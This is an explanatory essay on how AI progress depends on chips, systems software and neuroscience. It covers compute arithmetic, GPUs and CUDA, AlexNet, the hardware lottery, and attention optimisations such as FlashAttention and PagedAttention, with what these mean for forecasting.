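# How AI progress depends on hardware, systems software and neuroscience, and what this means for forecasts

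## What AI progress is built on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems for tasks that ordinarily take human intelligence, such as writing text or recognising faces. These systems improve partly because AI researchers find better methods, and partly because people in other fields make faster chips, write better programming tools, link more computers together or learn more about the brain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik argued that there is no sharp boundary between AI and these other fields. He wrote that AI software relies heavily on hardware, depends "at least a little bit" on programming languages, operating systems, distributed systems (many computers working on one job) and networks, and overlaps significantly with neuroscience. He also thought advanced AI would probably arrive gradually, with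 many sectors of society changing together.

This description is hard to dispute, but it is vague because "heavily" and "a little bit" are not quantities. Forecasters need to know what happens to AI if chips stop getting faster or if a compiler gets twice as good, and answering that takes some basic concepts.

### Neural networks and their arithmetic

Most leading AI systems today are neural networks. A neural network is a large amount of simple arithmetic in layers. Each unit in a layer (a "neuron", by loose analogy with the brain cell) takes numbers x₁, x₂, … from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable number, its weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function f to the sum:

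output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

In a network that processes images, the first layers may learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into more complex patterns, such as faces.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the correct one, works backward through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main stage of training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the trained network is called inference. It requires only the forward calculation, but must repeat it for every request. "Reasoning" systems, which write out intermediate steps before they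 answer, require much more computation for inference.

The arithmetic needed to train a neural network is easy to count. In one forward pass, each weight takes one multiplication and one addition. Engineers call each such operation on decimal numbers a FLOP (floating-point operation), so a layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights and takes about two million FLOP. The backward calculation takes roughly twice as many FLOP as the forward one, which gives the common rule of thumb that training a language model takes six FLOP per weight for each word or word fragment in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of text then needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

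All this calculation is usually called compute. For forecasts, the useful meaning of the word is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run a model. People also use it for the chips themselves or their speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

The standard chip for the job is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. An ordinary processor has a modest number of powerful cores, while a GPU has thousands of simple ones. As IEEE's *Graphics Processing Units* explains, training a network consists largely of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which many cores can do in parallel because each entry of the result is a separate sum. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 16,896 basic cores, according to TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer*. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, which at just under two billion cycles a second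 gives about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Special units for matrix multiplication, which work with less precise numbers, raise the figure to around 10¹⁵.

At that rate, one H100 would need about 16,000 years to complete Grok 4's training run, and 100,000 of them would need about two months. Real clusters take longer because none keeps its chips running at full speed. One reason is limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between a chip's memory and its calculating units. TU Berlin calls the raw core count misleading and notes that most scientific programs spend their time waiting for data rather than for arithmetic. Network size also matters, since a very small network may run more slowly on a GPU than on an ordinary processor, according to the University of Virginia's *GPUs for Deep Learning*.

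### From model code to chip

Several layers of software lie between a researcher's idea and the chip. The researcher usually describes the network in Python, which is convenient to write but slow to run, using PyTorch, a leading software library for neural networks. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes what PyTorch's compiler does with that code. Its front end, TorchDynamo, steps through the Python program symbolically and records the mathematical operations as a graph that shows which result feeds which operation. Another component derives the matching graph for the backward calculation. The back end, TorchInductor, then merges neighbouring operations, plans where to store intermediate results in memory, and writes kernels, which are small programs that carry out an operation on a particular chip.

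When the front end reaches Python code that it cannot handle, such as a branch that depends on a value not yet known, it compiles what it has and falls back to ordinary, slower Python. It also has bugs. Of the 123 that Yuan and colleagues studied, 88 crashed the program and 28 made the compiled program behave differently from the uncompiled one. The second kind is worse in a way, because a researcher may not notice it.

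Beneath the compiler, the operating system divides the machine's memory and processors among running programs, and a driver passes the kernels to the GPU. The CPU prepares the data, sends it to the GPU in batches and collects the results. No single chip could finish a large training run in a reasonable time, so software splits the model and its data across thousands of GPUs, which must keep exchanging partial results over a network. *Transformative AI and Compute* divides the hardware into logic (the part that calculates), memory and interconnect, and points out that each affects the performance of the others. For example, a fast logic unit spends most of its time waiting for data if its memory is slow.

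Xuhao Chen (2025), in *Software Performance Engineering*, a lecture at MIT, uses a small example to show how much software can matter when the chip stays the same. The task is to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on a machine with 18 ordinary processor cores. Every version of the program does the same arithmetic, about 137 billion operations.

| Version of the program | Time (seconds) | Share of the machine's peak speed |
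|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 21,042 | 0.001% |
| C, a compiled language | 1,156 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 0.3% |
| Work spread over all 18 cores | 3.0 | 5.4% |
| Matrices cut into blocks that suit the fast memory | 1.3 | 12.6% |
| Compiler uses the chip's vector instructions | 0.70 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions written by hand, with other tuning | 0.39 | 41.7% |

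The last version is 53,292 times faster than the first. Compilation accounts for a factor of about 110, through the move from Python to C, the compiler's optimisation switch and automatic vector instructions. The remaining factor of about 480 comes from a programmer rearranging the work to suit the machine, partly with a language extension for parallel loops.

The total is a poor forecast of future gains, because Chen calls matrix multiplication an exception and plain Python is an unusually bad starting point. Large models are trained with tools like PyTorch, which already calls expertly tuned kernels, so most of this gain has already been made. The case also shows that Tomasik's "at least a little bit" covers two separate questions. The first is how badly AI would suffer without good systems software (the programs between a model and the chip), and the answer is catastrophically. The second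 is how much further improvement in that software would speed AI up. That depends on how far current programs fall short of the chip's peak, and the last version in the table could gain at most another factor of 2.4. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* argues that software, algorithms and hardware design must take over as transistors stop shrinking. It expects substantial gains from them, but "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" ones with diminishing returns.

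### Effective compute

Better AI methods act somewhat like better hardware. They let a developer reach the same performance with less calculation, and forecasters therefore fold the two into one number:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute

If a new training method needs only a third of the compute the old one needed for the same result, its algorithmic efficiency is 3. If the developer also trains with 5 times as much compute, effective compute rises by a factor of 3 × 5 = 15, so the new model should perform about as well as one trained by the old method with 15 times the original compute.

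The factor of five in this example is realistic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020. The factor of three is much less certain. It matches an older estimate of the yearly gain from better methods, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and attributes much of the gain to better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. Multiplying that interval by the 5 for compute means a forecast has to allow for effective compute growing anywhere from 10 to 250 times a year.

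Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* calculates physical compute from how much money developers invest and how much performance each dollar buys. According to *Trends in AI*, training costs have grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by about 1.49. Multiplying these gives 5.2, which is close to the observed yearly growth in training compute, although they match only roughly because the price-performance figure covers only the years since 2023. Most of the growth attributed to hardware therefore seems to come from higher spending rather than better chips, though that spending would buy little without the work of chip designers.

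The formula's two factors are also not entirely independent, though it treats them as if they were. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that algorithmic gains are far larger at large compute scales than at small ones.

### When one input can replace another

Because the terms in the formula are multiplied together, a developer who is short of chips can reach the same effective compute with better algorithms. Economists call two inputs substitutes when one can replace the other, and complements when each is of little use without the other.

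Gas and electricity are substitutes for a bakery whose ovens can run on either. If gas runs short, the baker switches to electricity, and the bread is ready on time but costs more. Ovens and flour are complements. With oven space for 100 loaves a day and flour for 300, the bakery makes 100 loaves, and more flour changes nothing. Customers wait until another oven arrives. In symbols, output is a + b for perfect substitutes and the smaller of a and b for perfect complements. Tomasik makes the same point about self-improving AI with Liebig's law of the minimum, a rule from the study of plant growth that the scarcest resource, not the total, determines how much grows.

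The same reasoning applies to a shortage in any field that AI depends on. The shortage makes AI more expensive if something else can replace the missing input. Otherwise, it delays AI until that input becomes available, however much is spent elsewhere.

Some algorithmic improvements can substitute for chips, while others need a lot of chips to be useful. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts improvements to language models by whether they need a lot of compute to help, and tests them on small models. It measures each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. The improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. Those that depend on compute made the small models worse, and only matched the old method as the models grew. A developer with few chips can use the first kind as a substitute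 for hardware but gets nothing from the second, so a limit on chips would slow progress without stopping it.

The effects of chip scarcity can also change over time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can still expand faster than the world's chip supply, because other users hold most of it and the leading companies can take a larger share. While that lasts, scarcity mainly raises the prices they pay. Once they use most of the supply, their growth depends on how fast factories make new chips, and scarcity delays that growth.

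### Inputs, tools and ideas

Tomasik's list mixes dependencies that work in quite different ways, and evidence about one is a poor guide to another.

AI development uses up chip time, so an hour of a GPU spent on one training run is unavailable to another. A developer who wants ten times the compute has to buy or rent roughly ten times the chip-hours or wait for faster chips. This dependence is comparatively easy to measure because chips have prices, production figures and known speeds.

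Compilers, operating systems and networking software are tools that make the input usable. A company can write a better kernel once and copy it to 100,000 GPUs at almost no cost, so the benefit grows with the number of chips it has. The natural measure of these tools is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves, as in the last column of Chen's table. That share cannot exceed 100%, so the tools can speed up a given calculation only until it reaches the chip's peak speed. Going faster than that requires changing the calculation or the chip.

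Neuroscience supplies AI with ideas and measurements. The artificial neuron, for example, is a very simplified version of a biological one. If every neuroscience laboratory closed tomorrow, existing networks would run exactly as before, and AI would lose only what those laboratories were going to discover. That loss is hard to estimate, partly because AI researchers might have reached the same ideas by themselves. Measurements of the brain can also matter without improving any AI system, for instance when a forecaster uses the brain's computing power to estimate how much a machine would need. Tomasik expected the overlap with neuroscience to be greatest if whole brain emulation, a computer simulation that reproduces the working of a particular brain, came before AI that engineers build from scratch. In that case, AI would need detailed brain scans much as it now needs chips.

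## How graphics processors revived neural networks

Three researchers rediscovered backpropagation, the backward calculation still used to train neural networks, and published it in 1986 (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Computer History Museum). Yann LeCun soon used it to train networks that read handwritten digits. But networks with many layers stayed very hard to train, and for the next two decades other kinds of machine learning usually did as well or better. Graphics processors, which engineers had designed for video games, did much to change this.

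### Making graphics chips programmable

A graphics processor (GPU) fills a screen by running the same small program for thousands of pixels at once. In the early 2000s some researchers tried to use GPUs for other calculations, but they could program the chips only through the graphics interface, so they had to express a physics or learning problem as a drawing task. The chip maker Nvidia redesigned its GPUs in 2006 to handle both graphics and general calculation, and in 2007 it released CUDA, a small extension of the programming languages C and C++.

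*Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (Nickolls, Buck and colleagues, 2008) explains CUDA with the simple task of multiplying every number in one list by a constant and adding the results to a second list. An ordinary program loops through the lists one position at a time. With CUDA, the programmer writes a function for a single position and states how many copies, or threads, to run. The threads are grouped into blocks of 256 in this example, so lists of a million numbers need 3,907 blocks, and the chip assigns each block to available cores. Because no block may depend on another, the same program runs unchanged on a cheap laptop GPU and on one with many times as many cores.

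GPU threads run in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. If a branch sends half of a group one way and half the other, the chip runs the two paths one after the other, with half of the threads idle each time. GPUs are therefore good at long stretches of identical arithmetic and bad at programs whose threads often take different branches.

### Why neural networks fit

Training a neural network consists almost entirely of identical arithmetic operations. For example, a layer that connects 4,096 inputs to 11,008 neurons has about 45 million weights. If the program processes 192 training examples together, the layer's forward pass is one matrix multiplication with 11,008 × 192, or about 2.1 million, results. Each result is a sum of 4,096 products, and all the sums can be computed in parallel. The program also reads from memory less often, because it can use each weight it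 fetches for all 192 examples.

This layer comes from an early measurement of how fast GPUs could train such networks. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) compared a 240-core gaming card with a dual-core processor running well-tuned matrix software. Both were used to train deep belief networks, which learn patterns in unlabelled images one layer at a time. The times are for a million training examples.

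| Layer (inputs × neurons) | Dual-core processor | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 |

The speed-up grows with the size of the layer, partly because large matrices keep more of the GPU's cores busy. The ordinary processor also became less efficient on larger layers. From the second row to the last, the number of weights grows 11-fold and the GPU's time 9-fold, but the ordinary processor's time grows 42-fold, probably because the larger matrices no longer fit in its fast memory.

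With the GPU, a four-layer network with about 100 million weights took around a day to train instead of several weeks. The earlier deep belief networks that Raina and colleagues list had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights. The speedup depended heavily on the type of calculation. A network made of small overlapping patches, which needs many small matrix multiplications, ran only about 10 times faster. For sparse coding, another learning method, the researchers designed a new algorithm whose steps could run in parallel, and achieved a 5- to 15-fold speedup.

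### From 16,000 cores to twelve gaming cards

Google showed in 2012 that very large networks could also be trained on ordinary processors, given enough of them. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion weights on 10 million images from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The images were unlabelled, but one neuron learned to respond to faces. Used as a face detector, it was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always guessing "no face". Other neurons responded to cats and to human bodies.

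A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) repeated the result in a couple of days on three machines with four gaming GPUs each. The network was somewhat larger, with 1.8 billion weights, and its best face neuron reached 88%.

The team's first program for the central calculation reached 300 billion FLOP/s on GPUs capable of over a trillion. In this kind of network, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, so most entries in the weight matrix are zero, and ordinary matrix software could not exploit that. The researchers then changed the network to suit the GPU, grouping its neurons into blocks that share the same patch. This turned the calculation into a series of dense matrix multiplications, which ran at 700 to 900 billion FLOP/s.

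Coates and colleagues also used 16 machines to train a network with 11 billion weights, six times as many as the smaller network. Its best neurons were worse at recognising faces, bodies and cats than the smaller network's. The researchers suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

### AlexNet

A contest result in 2012 converted the field to neural networks. ImageNet is a collection of millions of web images labelled by paid online workers, and in its yearly competition, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes that year's winning entry, now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

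The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on extra images. One network alone scored 18.2%, still 8 percentage points better than the runner-up, which combined several classifiers. Each network had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 gaming cards. According to Hsu, the cards were in a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky put half of the network on each and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers.

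Most of the techniques were old. Backpropagation and convolution both dated from the 1980s at the latest. In convolution, a layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image, an arrangement partly inspired by the brain's visual system. Dropout was new. It switches off half the neurons in some layers at random during training so that the network does not just memorise its examples. The neurons also used a simpler function, f(x) = max(0, x), instead of the traditional S-shaped curve. In a test on a small network, that change alone cut the number of training passes needed to reach a given error by a factor of six.

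Without GPUs, each AlexNet training run would have taken a dual-core processor between two months and more than a year, if the speed-up was in the range that Raina and colleagues had measured. This estimate is crude because both the chips and the network were different. But Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it, which would have been impossible with runs that long. Google's cluster could have done this work without GPUs, but GPUs were the option available to two graduate students.

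### How much of the credit belongs to the chips

In an epilogue to a later reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues instead call the labelled images of ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". There is good evidence for this. In 2011 a Swiss laboratory trained a similar network, DanNet, on GPUs and won four image recognition contests with it. But the contests used small sets of images, and according to Hsu, most computer vision researchers kept using their existing methods.

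Data also did little without the right method and chips. ImageNet was complete in 2009, but the first two years of its competition brought only marginal progress. The 11-billion-weight network of Coates and colleagues had ample computing power and 10 million images, but no method that could make use of its size. Chips, data and methods were complements, in the sense of the bakery example. It is hard to give each a percentage of the credit because most of the result depended on having all three.

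Other resources could substitute for GPUs to a limited extent. The simpler neuron function reduced the need for a faster chip, and a company that owned 16,000 ordinary cores could use them in place of a dozen GPUs.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then at Google, generalised from such episodes in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for this reason. Ordinary processors fetch data from memory through a narrow channel and work through it largely in sequence, which makes them slow at multiplying large matrices. Engineers built special parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of these favoured LISP and Prolog, the languages of rule-based AI, and the few chips made for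 neural networks had no mass market to fund improved versions. GPUs had such a market because people bought them to play video games.

Her comparison of Google's cluster with its GPU successor is one of her most striking pieces of evidence. However, she says the successor used four GPUs, when it used twelve, with four in each of three machines.

The episode clearly shows that unsuitable chips held neural networks back, though they cannot account for the whole delay, because nothing like ImageNet existed in 1989 either. It is much weaker evidence for the other half of Hooker's claim, that neural networks won without being better than their rivals. Showing that would require finding a rival method that would have done as well on chips designed for it, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware.

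### Recurrent networks and transformers

Language models offer a second test. Until about 2017 the leading design for text was a recurrent network called the LSTM (long short-term memory). It reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers h that it updates at each word x. Leaving out the parts that control what it remembers and forgets, the update is:

hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

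W and U are matrices of weights, and f is a nonlinear function. The summary after word 1,000 depends on the summary after word 999, and so on back to the start, so the program has to take 1,000 steps in order, however many cores the chip has. Processing many texts side by side uses more of the cores but doesn't make any single text faster to process.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares the word at each position with the other words it may use and takes a weighted average of the information stored at their positions, instead of keeping a running summary. During training the whole text is already known, so the program can do this for every position at once, as a few large matrix multiplications. It hides later words from each position so that the network can't copy the word it is supposed to predict. The number of steps that must happen in order depends on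 the number of layers, typically dozens, not on the length of the text. Most of this advantage disappears when a trained transformer generates text, because each new word depends on the one before.

The transformer fits a GPU far better than the LSTM does, as Hooker's thesis would predict of the winning design. But it would also have an advantage on any chip, because it can look up a word from 900 positions back directly, while an LSTM has to carry everything forward in a summary of fixed size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also found transformers more efficient per FLOP, a measure that leaves out how fast a chip performs each operation. This is evidence that the transformer's success wasn't pure luck, but it isn't conclusive, because by then researchers had spent years refining the design that ran well on their machines.

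What happened to recurrence afterwards is also informative. Newer recurrent designs, such as Mamba (2023), drop the curved function from the update, which leaves something like hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ. Two such steps combine into one of the same form:

hₜ = (aₜaₜ₋₁)hₜ₋₂ + (aₜbₜ₋₁ + bₜ)

A program can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, covering 1,000 positions in about ten rounds instead of 1,000. Recurrence came back into use in this form, which suits GPUs.

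### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same history. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. In his account, computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if the amount they have were fixed, which leaves adding expert knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. A few years later, far more computation is available, and simpler methods that can use it do better. One of his examples is chess, where massive search with special hardware and software defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

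AlexNet fits this well. It learned its image features from examples, while its rivals relied on features that experts had designed. It did have some built-in knowledge, since convolution assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture, but much less than its rivals had.

Sutton's lesson has gaps as a guide to the future, and Hooker's account fills one of them. The LSTM and the transformer are both general methods that learn from data, and Sutton's lesson can't be used to choose between them because it treats computation as a single commodity with one falling price. The cost of parallel matrix multiplication has fallen much faster than the cost of long chains of dependent steps, so a successful method has to be general and also need the kind of computation that is getting cheaper. The lesson also doesn't predict how long a method will take to succeed, and someone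 who bet on neural networks in 1986 had to wait 26 years to be proved right.

### Whether today's chips lock in today's designs

Chip makers now deliberately design for neural networks, so it matters more whether a new method suits the hardware. The H100's matrix units are roughly 14 times as fast as its basic cores, partly because of their lower precision, and a method that cannot use them loses that advantage. Hooker cites capsule networks, a design meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips.

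*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware tuned for transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it over several rounds. But most text diffusion models contain a transformer and work on many positions at once, so they suit the same chips. A better example would be a design with long chains of dependent steps, or one that activates different small parts of itself for each input.

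Research also influences hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to write algorithms for chips that do not exist yet, and so create a market for them. Something like this happened with sparse networks, in which many weights are zero. They ran poorly on the chips of the 2010s, and manufacturers began to add support once enough researchers agreed that they were useful. But manufacturers follow demand, so an idea has to do well on old chips before anyone will build new ones for it. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if the use it serves lasts more than three years.

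Lock-in therefore makes most ideas more expensive to pursue but doesn't rule them out. A new design that is clearly better in small tests can survive a 14-fold handicap until the hardware catches up, as neural networks did. The designs at risk are those that show their advantage only with a great deal of compute, like the scale-dependent improvements in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. If such a design also runs badly on current chips, it will look like a failure in every experiment its inventors can afford.

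## How compilers and memory management made attention affordable

Transformers use a step called attention to compare each word with the others. The transformer suits GPUs, but for about five years after Google introduced it, the usual program for attention left GPUs waiting for data much of the time. Programmers largely fixed this without changing the transformer or the chip.

### The table of scores

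A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, attention uses three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the other token's value goes into the result for the first. With N tokens and lists of d numbers, the queries, keys and values form three matrices Q, K and V, each with N rows and d columns, and the calculation has three steps:

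S = QKᵀ / √d

P = softmax(S)

O = PV

Each row of S holds one token's scores for all the tokens. Softmax replaces each score s in the row with eˢ, then divides by the sum of these exponentials to give positive weights that add up to 1. The matching row of O is the weighted average of the values.

Q, K, V and O each have N × d entries, while S and P each have N × N. For a text of 8,192 tokens, S has about 67 million entries and takes up 134 MB at 2 bytes an entry, while each of the inputs takes up about 2 MB if d is 128. Doubling the length of the text doubles the size of the inputs and quadruples the size of S. Each transformer layer also runs attention in many parallel "heads", each with its own S table. For four texts of this length, a layer with 48 heads needs 192 of these tables, which take up about 26 GB.

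How fast a chip can process such tables depends on where it keeps them. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes the memory of Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip at the time. Its main memory holds 40 to 80 GB and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. Its on-chip memory is roughly ten times as fast, but holds only 192 KB in each of 108 processor groups, about 20 MB in total. A 134 MB table doesn't fit there, so the standard program writes S to main memory, reads it back to compute the softmax, writes P, and reads P back to multiply it by V.

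The A100's matrix units can do well over 100 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. Multiplying large matrices reuses each number often enough to keep those units busy, but softmax does only a few operations on each number, so its speed depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth. Engineers call the first kind of calculation compute-bound and the second memory-bound.

### FlashAttention

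Many researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it. Their methods did far less arithmetic, but many ran no faster because they didn't reduce memory traffic. Dao and colleagues instead computed attention exactly and changed the order of the operations.

FlashAttention cuts Q, K and V into blocks that fit in on-chip memory. It loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values, computes the patch of S for those blocks, and turns the patch into weights. It then multiplies the weights by the values, adds the result to a running total, and discards the patch, so it never stores all of S. This technique, called tiling, was already standard for matrix multiplication.

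Softmax makes tiling harder, because each weight depends on the sum of its entire row, and the program has seen only part of the row. The solution is a running softmax. In the form that later versions use, the program keeps three things for each row: the largest score so far (m), the sum so far (ℓ) and the output so far (o). When a new block arrives with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, it updates them:

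m′ = the larger of m and the highest new score

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′) vⱼ

After the last block, the output for the row is o/ℓ. Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials from growing too large for the chip's number format, and its effect cancels out in the final division.

Suppose a row's scores arrive in two blocks, (2, 1) and (4, 0). After the first block, the maximum m is 2 and the sum ℓ is 1 + e⁻¹, or about 1.37. The second block raises the maximum to 4, so the program multiplies the old sum by e⁻² (about 0.135) and adds 1 + e⁻⁴, which gives about 1.20. Subtracting 4 from all four scores and summing their exponentials at once gives the same number.

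Training also needs the weights in P for the backward calculation. FlashAttention saves only m and ℓ for each row and recomputes the patches. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic but cut main-memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Moving 40.3 GB takes an A100 at least 20 milliseconds, so memory traffic alone accounts for at least about half of the original time.

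The effect on a whole training run was smaller, since attention is only part of the computation. The table gives training times for the smallest GPT-2 on eight A100s. Hugging Face and Megatron-LM were widely used programs for training transformers. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Program | Text length (tokens) | Training time (days) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1,024 | 9.5 | 18.2 |
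| Megatron-LM | 1,024 | 4.7 | 18.2 |
| FlashAttention | 1,024 | 2.7 | 18.2 |
| FlashAttention | 4,096 | 3.6 | 17.5 |

The fairest comparison is with Megatron-LM, which Nvidia's engineers had already tuned. FlashAttention trains models 1.7 times as fast. For BERT, which reads only 512 tokens at a time, FlashAttention beat Nvidia's record training time by just 15%. Its advantage grows with the length of the text. In one test, a model must decide whether a path connects two points in a picture, which it reads pixel by pixel as 16,384 tokens. Earlier transformers either ran out of memory or did no better than guessing, but one with FlashAttention got 61.4% right.

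FlashAttention's arithmetic still grows with the square of the text's length, so some approximate methods overtake it on texts longer than about 1,000 tokens. There is little room to reduce memory traffic further. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can improve on FlashAttention's memory traffic by more than a constant factor across all sizes of on-chip memory.

### How each new chip moved the bottleneck

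FlashAttention-2 divided the work better among a GPU's cores. FlashAttention-3 was designed for Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, which can fetch data and multiply matrices at the same time. According to *Sim-FA* (2026), FlashAttention-3 assigns some groups of threads to fetch data and others to calculate, and computes the softmax of one block while the matrix units work on another.

FlashAttention-4 (2026) is for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. The B200's matrix units are twice as fast as the previous generation's, at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the units that compute exponentials and the bandwidth of on-chip memory have improved more slowly. For a typical tile, the exponentials now take as long as the matrix multiplications, 2,048 clock cycles. FlashAttention-4 therefore computes 10 to 25% of the exponentials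 with polynomials, which need only multiplications and additions, and skips the rescaling by e^(m − m′) when it can.

The next chip made this fix less necessary. *FLAMIA* (2026) reports that the B300 computes exponentials at twice the rate of the B200, so they take half as long as the matrix work and no longer delay it. Even within the Blackwell family, *MpFA* (2026) found that attention programs for the consumer chips cannot fully exploit the data-centre chips, which move data differently.

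The gains are also getting small. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) replaces the running maximum with a fixed constant in some cases. This removes the rescaling but works only while the scores stay within a certain range. On a B200, the program was on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4. Its forward pass was 13% faster when every token could use every other, but 1.5% slower when later tokens were hidden, as in most language models.

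In one profile of the forward pass, the matrix units were busy for about 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing the remaining idle time would speed it up by only 3.7%. The backward pass had more idle time, and an earlier version kept the matrix units busy only 75% of the time.

A programmer can get past this limit by using lower-precision arithmetic. *FLAMIA* uses 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, which the matrix units process faster than 16-bit ones. The risk is rounding error, and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) examines how low-precision training with FlashAttention can fail.

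### Borrowing paging from operating systems

Memory limits a trained model in a different way when it answers users. The model generates one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier ones. The program stores these in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

A model with 13 billion weights might have 40 layers and, for each token, store 5,120 numbers for keys and 5,120 for values in each layer. At 2 bytes a number, the weights occupy 26 GB and each token adds about 0.8 MB to the cache. To generate one token, an A100 has to read all the weights, which takes 13 milliseconds at 2 terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. A single user therefore gets at most 77 tokens a second, and faster matrix units would not raise that limit if the memory stayed the same.

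Serving many users together is more efficient because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. The number of users it can serve at once depends on how many caches fit in memory. Earlier systems typically reserved one unbroken stretch of memory per user, large enough for the longest answer that user might get. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, each user's cache takes up 1.7 GB, so the roughly 50 GB remaining on an 80 GB chip can hold caches for about 30 users, even if most conversations end after a few hundred tokens.

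Operating systems solved a similar problem in the 1960s with virtual memory. Each program sees one continuous range of addresses, while the operating system keeps the data in small pages scattered through physical memory and uses a table to find them. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon et al., 2023) applied this to the key-value cache. Its system, vLLM, divides each cache into blocks that hold a fixed number of tokens and can lie anywhere in memory. A conversation receives a new block only when it has filled the last one, so with blocks of 16 tokens it leaves at most 15 places unused. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a cache can also grow without being moved. Conversations that open with the same instructions can share the blocks that hold those instructions.

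If the average conversation in the example is 500 tokens long, paging makes room for about 120 users instead of 30. The chip then reads about 75 GB for each round of tokens instead of 38, because it has to read the additional users' caches. It produces four times as many tokens in twice the time, so output per second doubles. Kwon and colleagues measured two to four times the output of the best existing systems, with no loss of accuracy. Part of this gain comes from vLLM's scheduler, which can pause some requests to make room for others.

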